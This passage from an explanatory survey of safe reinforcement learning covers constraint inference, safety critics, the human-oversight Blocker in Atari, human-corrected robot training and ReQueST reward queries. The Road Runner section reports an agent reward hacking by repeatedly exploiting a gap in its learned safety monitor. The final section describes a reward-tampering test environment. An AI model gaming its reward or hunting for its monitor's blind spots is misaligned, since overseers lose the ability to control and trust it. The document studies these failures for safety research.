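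The two-step procedure is dangerous without a simulator, because the learner has to drive into the wood before the algorithm forbids it. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) moves these attempts into a learned simulator. Its method, CF-KKT, trains a dynamics model on safe demonstrations, changes the expert's actions slightly and predicts what would follow. If the changed actions would earn more reward than the originals, including the reward expected afterwards, the method labels them a violation. For example, if an expert always takes a bend at 50 km/h and the model predicts that 60 would save time, 60 is probably unsafe. The label is wrong if the expert was merely slow or the model's prediction is inaccurate.

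Zhang and colleagues tested CF-KKT on five simulated robots against ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from fixed recordings. ICSDICE received 200,000 additional recorded steps from policies that might break the constraint, while CF-KKT learned its constraint only from the 50,000 expert steps. CF-KKT's policies still committed 35 to 97 per cent fewer violations than ICSDICE's. On a four-legged robot, the rate was 3 violations per 1,000 steps instead of 88, but on another robot it was still 15. CF-KKT also requires a known reward.

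*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) avoids searching through possible sets of constraints. Its function gives each action a probability of being safe, meaning similar to what the experts did, and multiplies these probabilities over a trajectory. A drive of 100 actions with a probability of 0.99 each scores 0.37. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) applies the two-step procedure to control barrier functions, which engineers use to filter out actions that would take a robot from safe states to unsafe ones.

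### Learning from recorded failures

A team that has recordings of failures can use them to train a safety critic instead of inferring the danger from what experts avoid. The critic is a network that estimates the chance of a future failure after a given action. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) trains the critic first, then uses it to restrict what policies may do while they learn new tasks.

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, add a second policy that tries to get the robot back to safety. Their critic learns from the rule

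$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if the current state is a failure and 0 otherwise. A failure ends the episode. With a discount factor $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ of 0.65, a certain collision three steps ahead has a risk of 0.65³ ≈ 0.27, and one four steps ahead has a risk of 0.18. If the threshold is 0.2, the recovery policy takes over when the collision is three steps away.

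The task policy performs the task and the recovery policy only reduces risk, so neither has to balance task performance against safety. When the recovery policy steps in, the algorithm records the outcome as if the task policy's rejected action had caused it. The task policy can then learn which proposed actions lead to an interruption. Without this relabeling, the robot rarely completed its task.

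Counts of violations that start only when the task policy begins to learn leave out those in the data collected beforehand. In Navigation 2, a simulated task in which a point must reach a goal without hitting obstacles, Recovery RL with a model-free recovery policy had no violations during training. But its critic had already learned from 8,000 recorded steps, 778 of which were violations. Thananjeyan and colleagues collected these steps by starting the point in random places and steering it into the nearest obstacle. They did much the same with the arm of a real surgical robot before an experiment, and 649 of the 6,000 recorded steps were violations.

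They argue that people can supervise such collisions, which makes them less dangerous than a learner's uncontrolled ones. This is reasonable for a robot arm that gently touches a plastic obstacle, but not for a car hitting a pedestrian. The method may need fewer failures than most of the experiments used. When a robot had to lift a block without toppling others, 1,000 recorded steps were enough instead of 20,000. These would include about 18 violations at the rate in the full recordings.

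The critic can also miss dangers. On the surgical robot, which relied on camera images, the recovery policy was not in control during any of the violations because the critic had failed to detect them in advance. In most of the simulated tasks, the recovery policy was usually already in control when a violation happened, so the critic had noticed the danger but the robot couldn't escape it.

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains a critic to overestimate the chance of failure and proves an upper limit on the probability of failures during training. It states that learning a complex skill without any failures is probably impossible. In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) prove that their filter keeps a robot safe if its learned values are exactly right. They acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold otherwise, and recommend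 raising the filter's threshold to make it more cautious.

### Testing a learned constraint

Lindner and colleagues could confirm that every policy they found in the hull was safe because their simulator contained the true limits. Zhang and colleagues also counted violations with a coded rule hidden from the learner. A team with no written rule can't check its policies in either of these ways.

One way to test a constraint learned with CoCoRL is to set aside some of the safe demonstrations and check whether the constraint permits them. This would reveal a constraint that is too strict, but not one that lacks a necessary prohibition, because a constraint that permits everything would pass. Finding missing prohibitions takes examples of unsafe behaviour and someone who can recognise them. The same is true of reward models trained on people's judgements and of the costs that language models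 learn from data.

People can watch the new policy drive in a good simulator and mark what it does wrong. If they don't have a good simulator, they have to test the policy on the real machine, with a person ready to stop it.

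## Human intervention in Atari: a person blocks dangerous actions

A person can protect a machine from the start of training by standing ready to stop it, as a driving instructor does with a learner. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) based a training method on this safeguard and tested whether an agent could learn Atari games without a single catastrophe. In their method, HIRL (human intervention reinforcement learning), the person only has to recognise a dangerous action just before it happens, so no simulator or written rule is needed.

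"Trial without Error" defines a catastrophic action as one that the overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. A car may drive too slowly while it learns, but it must never hit a pedestrian. Because no catastrophic action is allowed at any point in training, this limit is much stricter than the average budgets in Safety Gym.

### From a person's decisions to a Blocker

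At each step, the overseer sees the current state and the agent's proposed action. A harmless action goes ahead. If the action is catastrophic, the overseer sends a safe one to the environment instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its usual reward. The agent can then learn to stop proposing the catastrophic action without ever carrying it out.

Nobody can watch an agent for the millions of steps it needs to learn a game. The software therefore records each state, each proposed action and whether the person blocked it. These records train the Blocker, a neural network that imitates the person's decisions. When the Blocker does well on records left out of its training, it permanently takes over from the person.

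The Blocker gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1, and blocks the action if the score is above a threshold. The threshold should be low, because a missed catastrophe defeats the purpose of the method, while a needless block only slows learning. Suppose known catastrophes score between 0.3 and 0.99, and most harmless actions score below 0.05 but a few reach 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 would miss some catastrophes, while a threshold of 0.2 would catch them all but also block a few harmless actions. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent has enough freedom to learn the task.

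No threshold can guarantee that the Blocker will catch every future catastrophe. If it catches all of 120 test examples, we can be 95 per cent confident only that it misses fewer than about 2.5 per cent of similar ones. New catastrophes may also differ from the test examples, because the agent reaches new situations as it improves.

The Blocker also needs a safe action to replace each blocked one. The experiments used simple rules to choose it. In Pong, the replacement was always "up", and in Space Invaders it was the agent's own move without the shot. In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again until an action passed. The action with the lowest danger score always passed, so the agent never ran out of options.

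### Three games with invented catastrophes

The researchers defined one kind of event as catastrophic in each game. In Pong, a form of table tennis, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen, although this does no harm in the normal game. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot the barriers that protect it. In Road Runner, where a bird runs from a coyote, the agent must not lose a life on the first level.

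Two of the researchers acted as overseers. They slowed each game down and watched every frame for about four hours, then paused the game to train the Blocker. The agent then played for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed under the Blocker's control.

All these catastrophes are "locally avoidable", meaning that a different action at the last moment can still prevent them. For example, the Pong paddle can move up just before it enters the forbidden zone. Losing a point in Pong is often not locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake can come hundreds of frames before the ball gets past the paddle. To prevent the loss, an overseer would have to play well enough to notice the mistake when it happened. Driving involves both kinds of danger. A driver can brake for a pedestrian some way ahead, but if a car enters an icy bend too fast, a crash may be unavoidable even before the car starts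 to skid. SOOPER handles delayed dangers by predicting the rest of the drive, whereas HIRL relies on the overseer's foresight.

Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With HIRL, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000. At the lower rate, ten million frames would still include about 1,000 deaths.

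A team can also reuse a Blocker with other agents. Saunders and colleagues tried the Pong Blocker on agents with different networks, one that used a different learning algorithm, and one that they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker stopped every attempt to enter the zone, and all the agents mastered the game. However, the Pong rule depends only on the position of one paddle, so this result may not carry over to dangers that are harder to recognise.

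In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left, and after being penalised for shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of it. The overseer would have had to watch for an estimated 70 hours to collect enough examples involving the other two barriers. The researchers therefore started some episodes in the centre or on the right. Doing the same with a real car would mean placing it next to each hazard in turn, which is reasonable only if the person in the driving seat always reacts in time.

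### How the agent found a gap in the Blocker

An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker failed badly. The game has a well-known loophole that lets the bird repeat part of the first level by dying at exactly the right moment. Agents earn more points there than on the second level, which takes them a long time to master. An agent that learns to die for these extra points is reward hacking.

The Blocker prevented the usual version of this trick, and deaths were rare for most of training. After 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. Videos showed the bird running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner, where it waited for the coyote. Saunders and colleagues think the Blocker failed because this position looks different from the others.

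The agent did not need to understand the Blocker to do this. Random exploration eventually produced a death that the Blocker failed to stop, and the extra points made the agent repeat it. In effect, the agent searched for the Blocker's mistakes over millions of frames. A low average error rate is not enough to make a Blocker safe, because the agent will keep returning to any mistake that earns it points.

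The researchers then checked the 20,000 frames in the Blocker's training data and found that some labels were wrong. They spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the Blocker, which reduced the death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. But they looked for the errors only after the agent had started dying, so in a real environment they would have discovered the problem through accidents. Saunders and colleagues recommend bringing the person back for more oversight as the agent's behaviour changes, which might reveal such problems sooner.

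### Why a penalty alone did not prevent catastrophes

The researchers tested whether an agent could learn from penalties to avoid catastrophic actions, which would make a permanent Blocker unnecessary. They trained another agent that started under a human overseer who blocked these actions. After that period, the agent still received a penalty for each catastrophic action, but nothing blocked the action. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most the agent could earn in an episode, so the agent could never earn enough to offset a catastrophe. The algorithm used for Space Invaders limited every reward and penalty to one point, which made such a large penalty impossible.

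This agent had far fewer catastrophes than one without any oversight, but it kept having them in all three games. Saunders and colleagues attribute this in Pong to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned from old data as it trains on new data. Once an agent has learned to stay away from the bottom of the screen, it collects no more experience there. Its network keeps changing as it learns about other situations, and these changes can alter its behaviour near the bottom. Eventually the agent enters the forbidden zone, receives a penalty and learns to avoid it again.

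Another possible explanation was that the policy chooses its actions partly at random, so it might pick a bad one by chance. To separate the two causes, the researchers counted how often a trained Pong agent attempted a catastrophe while the Blocker was protecting it:

| Learning | Choice of action | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| continues | random, following the policy's probabilities | 0.012 |
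| continues | always the most probable action | 0.079 |
| switched off | random, following the policy's probabilities | 0.003 |
| switched off | always the most probable action | 0 |

When the randomness was removed, the attempts became more frequent while learning continued and fell only when learning stopped, which suggests that chance was not the main cause. The network's probabilities also support the forgetting explanation. After the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 30 per cent.

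The results also show that an agent trained with HIRL is not safe by itself. The agent that had no catastrophes in Pong still attempted about one every 80 episodes, and only the Blocker prevented them. A team that removed the Blocker after training would at least have to stop the agent from learning further.

### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's working time, $C$, with a simple formula:

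$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person takes to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as training examples. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, there were 166 observations per catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 catastrophes. Multiplying these gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

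Pong took little human time because an untrained agent makes many mistakes. After about 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of watching around the clock. At a tenth of a second per observation, which the researchers regard as the limit of human speed, it would still have taken two weeks.

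The method therefore takes the most human time when the agent is already fairly safe, even though people would prefer to start with such an agent on a real machine. Faster learning can increase the time needed, because an agent that quickly learns to avoid catastrophes provides fewer examples of them. The person must also watch for longer when the danger is hard to reach. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player can fall off ledges in many rooms, and an agent of that period might have needed 100 million frames to find them all. Saunders and colleagues estimate that overseeing the agent would take at least a year.

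The environment also has to be slow enough for a person to react. Researchers can slow down an Atari game but not traffic. SOOPER's race car would make 48 decisions in the 0.8 seconds that the Pong overseer needed for one. A person overseeing a cooling plant would have plenty of time to react, but at one decision every five minutes, collecting the 19,920 observations used in Pong would take 69 days.

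Saunders and colleagues conclude that their version of HIRL would not scale to more complex environments, and they suggest several ways to reduce the human labour. An agent could deliberately seek out catastrophes while the person blocks them, which would lower $\rho$. The overseer could explain what made an action dangerous, so that the Blocker could learn from fewer examples. An agent could also call the person only when it nears a danger or an unfamiliar situation, provided it never fails to call when it should. Later work on mentors proves when this is possible. They also suggest learning a model of the world from safe regions, which is close to the idea behind ReQueST.

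### Robots with a person at the controls

Researchers now often train real robots with a person who can take over. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, which teaches robot arms to do assembly work using camera images. An operator first performs the task 20 to 30 times by remote control. The team also trains a network to recognise from the images whether the task is complete, and the network's output is the robot's main reward.

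The robot then practises while the operator watches. When it gets into trouble, the operator steers it for a while with a joystick-like device called a SpaceMouse. HIL-SERL stores these corrections both with the original demonstrations and with the robot's own experience. Each training batch draws equally on the two stores, so the corrections have extra influence. They show the robot what to do, whereas a block in HIRL mainly teaches the agent what to avoid. HIL-SERL has no Blocker, and the operator intervenes less as the robot improves.

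The robots learned nearly all the tasks in between 1 and 2.5 hours, and succeeded in all of the 100 test trials for each. The table compares HIL-SERL with imitation learning and with a version that started from 200 demonstrations but received no corrections:

| Task | Training time (hours) | HIL-SERL success (per cent) | Imitation success (per cent) | Success without corrections (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
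| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 100 | 29 | 48 |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 | 100 | 41 | 0 |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 | 100 | 2 | not tested |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 100 | 46 | 100 |

In the three assembly tasks, the imitation learner received as many demonstrations and corrections as HIL-SERL, so practice with a reward accounts for much of the difference between them. The robot needed corrections to learn the dashboard task but not to learn to flip an object. The team used only demonstrations to teach the robot to knock one block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, because they decided corrections were impractical.

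Luo, Xu and colleagues measured the operator's involvement as the share of time steps under human control, which fell to zero by the end of training. Early takeovers were long, and later ones were shorter because the operator had smaller mistakes to correct. The team warns against repeatedly giving long takeovers that finish the task, especially early on, because the robot then overestimates how well its own actions will turn out.

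Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, uses corrections with a much larger model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The company's *π*0.6* (2025) compares the operator to a coach who corrects a student's mistakes. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe the method, RECAP, in detail. The robot attempts a task, sometimes with corrections, and people record whether it succeeded. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. The software uses these predictions to label each robot action as good or bad, depending on how much it helped, but labels every human correction as good. The model trains on all the labeled actions, and when it is in use, the software prompts it to produce good ones.

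RECAP more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final success rate was above 90 per cent on every task except the varied laundry. In one demonstration, the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight.

Operators made corrections in 429 of the 843 practice attempts at making coffee and in 287 of the 737 with varied laundry. These figures are for whole attempts, so they aren't comparable with HIL-SERL's share of time steps. For folding T-shirts and shorts, the robot practised without corrections, in two rounds of 300 attempts, and its output per hour still rose by 50 per cent. It was already close to the operator's speed, which made useful corrections difficult. Amin and colleagues see corrections as a way to fix large mistakes and help the robot find new solutions, but not to improve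 details such as speed.

### Whether takeovers make training safer

In most of this work, takeovers mainly speed up learning, although they also prevent some damage. Luo, Xu and colleagues tell operators to intervene when the robot reaches a state it can't recover from or is merely stuck. The main protection against harmful force comes from a program that controls the arm 1,000 times a second.

In most tasks, this controller acts like a spring between the arm's actual position and the position the policy requests. A distant target would create a large force, so the program limits the distance between the two positions. If the stiffness is 1,000 newtons per metre and the limit is one centimetre, the spring can pull with at most 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. Luo, Xu and colleagues require the controller to be safe enough for the robot to try random actions. They therefore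 use a coded rule for an important danger, whereas Saunders and colleagues had no such rule.

A guideline in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) shows the difference in purpose. The operator completes the task for the robot in the first three to five episodes. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, the operator lets it continue until time runs out, and gives another full demonstration only after five failures in a row. An overseer in HIRL would have to intervene if going off course could hurt someone. The guideline is reasonable only because the robot explores within safety boundaries.

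Human corrections are also not always good, although RECAP labels them all as good. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes the experts always act well. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of remote control supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to take over when progress stalled, and their action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections. An imperfect correction can still prevent an accident, but a robot that copies it may learn a worse way of doing the task.

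The takeover rate is an unreliable measure of safety during training, since an operator may leave a robot alone while it damages something, or take over when there is no danger. *GAINS* (2026) therefore counts safety violations separately from human interventions. An episode ends in a violation if the robot leaves its workspace, moves too fast or hits itself. A program can easily check for all three, but the count would miss a danger that only a person could recognise.

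Some teams use takeovers mainly for safety. In *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026), an installer steps in to keep the work safe and recoverable, but not to correct slightly inefficient movements. Saunders and colleagues drew a similar distinction between catastrophic and merely poor actions.

Other teams are trying to automate the takeovers, much as HIRL did with its Blocker. On five tasks with a real robot arm, the learned intervention agent in *UniIntervene* (2026) reduced human interventions by 57 per cent compared with HIL-SERL and raised average success by 8.6 per cent. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), still lets a person override the robot as a separate safety measure. *SafeExplorer* (2026) uses an automatic recovery controller to reduce a walking robot's falls during training, but so far only in simulation. The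 paper states that complete safety would still require human supervision and emergency stops.

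## ReQueST: asking people about imagined behaviour

The overseer in HIRL had to wait for the agent to attempt something dangerous, and the wait grew longer as the agent improved. ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation) generates dangerous behaviour on demand in a learned simulator, where a person can judge it before the agent acts in the real environment. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues describe this in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2020) as asking "what if?" questions. They assume the agent starts without knowing how the environment works, what earns reward or which states are unsafe. A person knows the rewards and unsafe states, but that person's time is expensive.

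*Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019), a blog post about the method, explains why earlier ways of learning from feedback don't suit this setting. With those methods, people evaluate what the agent has already done, so a robot has to drive into a ditch before anyone can mark the ditch as bad.

### From recordings to a reward model

ReQueST starts by training a simulator on recorded trajectories, which don't need to include rewards. The simulator includes a dynamics model and a generative model that produces plausible starting states, such as a car somewhere on a track. When the states are images, another network turns the predictions back into pictures for a person to look at.

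The software then synthesises a query, a short imagined trajectory. The person labels each transition in it (each step from one state to the next) as good, neutral or unsafe. When Kazantzidis and colleagues ran ReQueST on a driving game, "good" meant reaching a new patch of road, "neutral" meant staying on road the car had already visited, and "unsafe" meant touching the grass or kerb.

An ensemble of classifiers learns to predict these labels and serves as the reward model. Each classifier assigns a probability to each label, and each label has a fixed value. Suppose good is worth 1, neutral 0 and unsafe −10. If the average prediction for a transition is 60 per cent good, 35 per cent neutral and 5 per cent unsafe, its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Shifting two percentage points from neutral to unsafe would lower the expected reward to −0.1.

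The software uses the updated reward model to synthesise new queries, and the cycle continues until the person is satisfied with the model's predictions. The agent starts work in the real environment only after that. It uses model predictive control, so it has no policy to train.

The fixed values bring back the problem of choosing a penalty, because the person decides which transitions are unsafe but not how much they count against useful ones. With the values above, a plan that crosses the grass for one step and reaches twelve new patches of road scores 12 − 10 = 2. A plan that stays on the road but reaches only one new patch scores 1, so the planner drives across the grass.

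### Choosing what to ask

Most random drives would tell the reward model little that it didn't already know. ReQueST therefore searches for the trajectory τ with the highest score:

$$\max_\tau\; U(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

$U(\tau)$ measures how useful the person's labels are likely to be, and $p(\tau)$ is the likelihood of the trajectory according to the learned simulator. For a trajectory that starts in state $s_0$,

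$$\log p(\tau) = \log p(s_0) + \sum_t \log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The search starts from a rough trajectory and calculates how a small change to each of its numbers would affect the score. It then shifts all the numbers in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. Without the second term, it could produce a very informative trajectory that no car could follow, such as one that jumps from one side of the map to the other. The likelihood of such a jump is tiny, so the second term lowers the trajectory's score.

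The weight λ sets the balance between realistic and informative queries. Suppose an ordinary bend has a usefulness of 2 and a log-likelihood of −5, while a strange skid has a usefulness of 8 and a log-likelihood of −40. With λ = 0.1, the bend scores 1.5 and the skid scores 4, so the software shows the skid. With λ = 1, the scores are −3 and −32, so the software shows the bend. The choice changes when λ is about 0.17.

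ReQueST uses four measures of usefulness, each of which produces a different kind of query.

ReQueST generates uncertainty-maximising queries by searching for transitions on which the classifiers disagree. If three classifiers put the chance of "unsafe" at 10, 50 and 90 per cent, any answer will correct at least one of them substantially. These queries expose gaps in the reward model, but they can't reveal a mistake that all the classifiers share.

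A reward-maximising query can find some of those shared mistakes, because it shows the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, however confident the classifiers are. Suppose they have all learned that grey road ahead of the car is good, but not that the road has to be new. The query might show a car circling over the same few patches. The person labels those transitions neutral, and the next version of the reward model no longer favours them.

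A reward-maximising query searches for the highest predicted reward in the simulator, as the planner will later do at deployment. The query can therefore reveal reward hacking in imagined driving, before the agent is deployed. In HIRL's Road Runner experiment, by contrast, the researchers discovered the gap in their Blocker only because the agent started dying.

A reward-minimising query shows the person imagined behaviour chosen for its low predicted reward. This supplies examples of danger, which may be rare in the recordings. Saunders and colleagues had suggested that an agent could seek out catastrophes while a person blocked them, and ReQueST applies the same idea to imagined behaviour. These queries can also expose false alarms. If the person labels a supposed disaster neutral, the reward model's prediction was too low and would have kept the agent out of a harmless area.

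A novelty-maximising query selects trajectories unlike those the person has already labelled, whatever their predicted reward. This helps find dangers that the reward model does not predict, in regions where the classifiers happen to agree even though none of them has training data from there.

### A trap on the far side of the goal

Reddy and colleagues tested whether this would reveal a danger the agent had no reason to encounter. In their navigation task, a point moves around a square with a goal region towards the lower left and a trap towards the upper right. The agent starts in the lower left corner, at (0, 0), during training, but in the upper right corner, at (1, 1), during the test, with the trap between it and the goal.

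An agent that learns from its own behaviour finds the goal almost immediately in training and has little reason to explore further. Its reward model receives no labels from the upper right, so its predictions there are guesses. Leike and Reddy report that models trained this way missed the trap completely and misjudged the extent of the goal. In the test, such an agent can head straight for the goal and enter the trap.

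With ReQueST, a novelty-maximising query can start in the upper right because no earlier query has been there. Suppose it produces an "unsafe" label at (0.75, 0.75) and a "neutral" one at (0.90, 0.90). The edge of the trap lies somewhere between them, and the classifiers are likely to disagree most there. If each uncertainty-maximising query adds a label in the middle of the remaining gap, five more labels reduce the gap from 0.15 to less than 0.005 in each coordinate. A few queries can therefore locate a boundary precisely once something has revealed that the trap exists.

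The reward model learned to recognise all the unsafe states without the agent visiting any of them. As the number of queries grew, the crash rate in the test environment fell from about 90 per cent to zero. The comparison methods learned from random trajectories or from an agent pursuing the highest predicted reward. Their success rate stayed at zero and their crash rates stayed between 70 and 90 per cent, however many labels they received.

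ReQueST's agent reached the goal in only about 60 to 80 per cent of tests. Since it hardly ever crashed by then, it must have avoided the trap but never reached the goal in most of the failed tests. This is better than crashing, but a robot that failed to complete a third of its deliveries would need more work.

The task also suits the method unusually well. A step to the left probably has the same effect anywhere in the square, so a simulator that has learned how the agent moves near the start can predict how it moves near the trap. The trap mainly changes the reward, which the person supplies. An icy patch would be harder because it changes how the car moves, and the simulator can't learn this from recordings of dry road.

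### Car Racing

The second main test was Car Racing, a video game in which a car seen from above must cover as many patches of road as possible and keep off the grass. The agent receives images instead of coordinates. ReQueST's score peaked at nearly 1,700, while the comparison methods stayed below 1,000. The score reflects both progress along the road and driving on the grass, so it doesn't show how often the car left the road.

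Leike and Reddy describe queries that the software generated with a fully trained reward model:

| Query | What the car does |
|---|---|
| highest uncertainty | drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| highest predicted reward | follows the road round a bend |
| lowest predicted reward | leaves the road as quickly as possible |
| highest novelty | stays still |

A person can use these clips to judge when to stop labelling. If the behaviour the reward model rates best looks good and the behaviour it rates worst looks bad, the model is at least right about the extremes. The uncertain clip shows the edge of the road, where even a person might hesitate over the label. This check is informal, and it doesn't give a calculated limit on how often the deployed agent will fail.

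On the project's website, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues compare these clips with others from a more informative setting. In the second set, most of the behaviours look similar but less realistic. The novelty-maximising car, however, behaves completely differently and heads for the white void beyond the edge of the map. The void is unlike anything the person has labelled before, but labelling it teaches the agent little about driving on the track.

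Reddy and colleagues also varied λ and left out some of the four kinds of query. The best value of λ differed between tasks, and the usefulness of each kind of query depended on the task and on how much data had already been collected. These settings are hard to choose without a real simulator. The researchers could measure the effect of each one by letting the agent drive in test environments, where a crash harmed nobody. On a real road, a team would have to choose λ by inspecting the queries, or deploy several agents and risk crashes to compare them.

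### When the simulator is wrong

The likelihood term keeps queries close to what is possible in the learned simulator, but it can't detect the simulator's errors. If the simulator has wrongly learned that a car can pass through a wall, it gives a high likelihood to a trajectory in which the car does so.

A person's labels may make this worse. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates this with two imagined routes through a maze. One takes seven steps, and the other reaches the goal in three by passing through a wall. Someone asked which route does the task better may choose the shorter one. The reward model then learns to value behaviour that is possible only because of a fault in the simulator. ReQueST's labels carry the same risk, because "good" describes the result of a transition and the person has no label for "impossible".

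RENEW uses judgements of which of two imagined trajectories is more physically realistic to correct the simulator itself. It concentrates on situations where the predictions of an ensemble of simulators differ. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 judgements raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent, compared with 93.2 per cent when the situations were chosen at random. A program supplied the judgements, so the result doesn't show how well people would do.

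Such questions work much better for repairing a simulator than for building one. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained simulators only on such comparisons, they needed about a million answers to reach errors comparable to those of simulators trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. Recordings are therefore still the practical starting point, and how a team obtains them matters for safety.

### Where the recordings come from

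In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah praises the four kinds of query but rejects the conclusion that ReQueST trains an agent without visiting unsafe states, because the random agent that supplied the recordings was certain to enter some. The zero in the navigation result therefore counts only visits to unsafe states while the reward model learns. Ray and colleagues proposed a standard for Safety Gym that counts everything the agent does in training, which would include the random agent's visits.

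Leike and Reddy suggest that the recordings could come from safe experts instead. Shah replies that a simulator trained only on safe behaviour will generate only safe behaviour. The person will never see a crash to label, so the reward model won't learn that crashes are bad. The agent must then either stick to what the experts did or eventually find the unsafe states for itself. Shah accepts that the simulator might generalise correctly to unsafe states but thinks this is unlikely.

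This is the most serious objection to the method, though Shah probably overstates it. The dynamics model predicts the result of an action whether or not an expert would have taken it. If the recordings include cars close to the edge of the road and cars turning sharply, the model may correctly predict that a sharp turn at the edge takes the car onto the grass. It can't predict whether the grass hides a ditch, but the person doesn't need to know that to label the transition unsafe.

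The answer therefore depends on how close the experts came to the danger. Recordings of people who always keep to the middle of the road would be much less useful. A high λ could also hide dangers, because it lowers the score of any query that starts in a place missing from the recordings. In a later test with human data, Rahtz and colleagues found that leaving out the unsafe recordings did not significantly change the finished agent's safety, which is evidence against Shah's pessimism about generalisation.

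### Simulated users and the price of a label

The code that Reddy and colleagues released as *ReQueST* takes every label from a synthetic oracle, a program that stands in for a person. It does this for navigation, Car Racing and a third task based on images of handwritten digits. People can get bored or misjudge a blurred picture, but the oracle doesn't, and its labels are free.

ReQueST is slow and laborious for real people. Kazantzidis and colleagues found that their computer took more than three minutes to synthesise one 50-step query, which the person then had to give 49 labels. They avoid synthesising queries by letting a person drive in the learned simulator.

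Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, also object to labelling every state. In their method, MoP-RL, a person sees two imagined trajectories and says only which one they prefer. One comparison takes less effort than 49 labels but provides less information, because it doesn't identify the step where the worse trajectory went wrong.

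MoP-RL gets its trajectories as a by-product of planning. The planner samples many action sequences, keeps those with the highest predicted reward, samples new ones near them and repeats. MoP-RL saves some sequences from every round, so the person can compare poor early ones with better later ones. It then selects the pairs whose comparison should reveal most about the reward.

ReQueST can also start with a rough reward model before anyone answers a question. To build it, a network first learns to imitate a few human demonstrations. The software then runs this network in the learned simulator with different amounts of random noise in its actions, and treats the less noisy runs as better. Using the simulator avoids the damage that noisy runs could cause on a real robot.

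However, MoP-RL is less strict about safety than ReQueST in another respect. Its agent acts in the real environment while the reward model is still learning, and the data for its simulator come from random or novelty-seeking exploration. Liu and colleagues aim to reduce real interaction, not to keep the agent out of unsafe states until a person has approved the reward model.

*CRED* (2026) varies the imagined environment as well as the trajectories, so that the two options a person compares differ in ways that matter. If neither route crosses any grass, for example, the person's choice doesn't show how much they mind driving on it.

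Leike and Reddy acknowledged that they had demonstrated ReQueST only in simulated worlds with fairly simple dynamics, and that a good simulator can be hard to learn for more complex visual tasks. They proposed testing it in 3D environments with more realistic physics and other agents. Rahtz and colleagues took up the 3D part of this proposal and replaced the oracle with human contractors.

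## ReQueST in a 3D world with human contractors

Rahtz and colleagues (2022) tested whether ReQueST still works when the agent sees a 3D world in the first person and people supply all the data. The experiment could have failed if the learned simulator's images were too poor for anyone to judge, or if people had to provide an impractical amount of data.

### Apples, a cliff edge and two blocks

The agent moves around a small arena in Unity, a game engine. Two apples lie in the open, and a third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. The agent eats an apple by getting close to it. An attempt ends when the agent eats the third apple or after 900 steps, which is about 15 seconds of play.

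One version of the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge. A fall counts as unsafe and ends the attempt.

The other version tests reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the equipment that delivers its reward. Two red blocks stand in the arena, and the distance between them determines the reward. They are about a metre apart when the reward is 0, and the environment moves one of them, the offset block, a metre further away to send a reward of 1. If the agent bumps into the offset block, the environment corrects its position at the next step. But if the agent moves the other one, the base block, the error lasts until the attempt ends. An agent that pushed the base block a metre further away with 600 steps left could collect about 600 points, while eating all three apples earns only 3. Touching either block counts as unsafe.

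Each version comes in three sizes. Apples always appear in the same area, so a larger arena makes the task easier by putting the edge or the blocks further from the apples.

### Recordings of careful exploration

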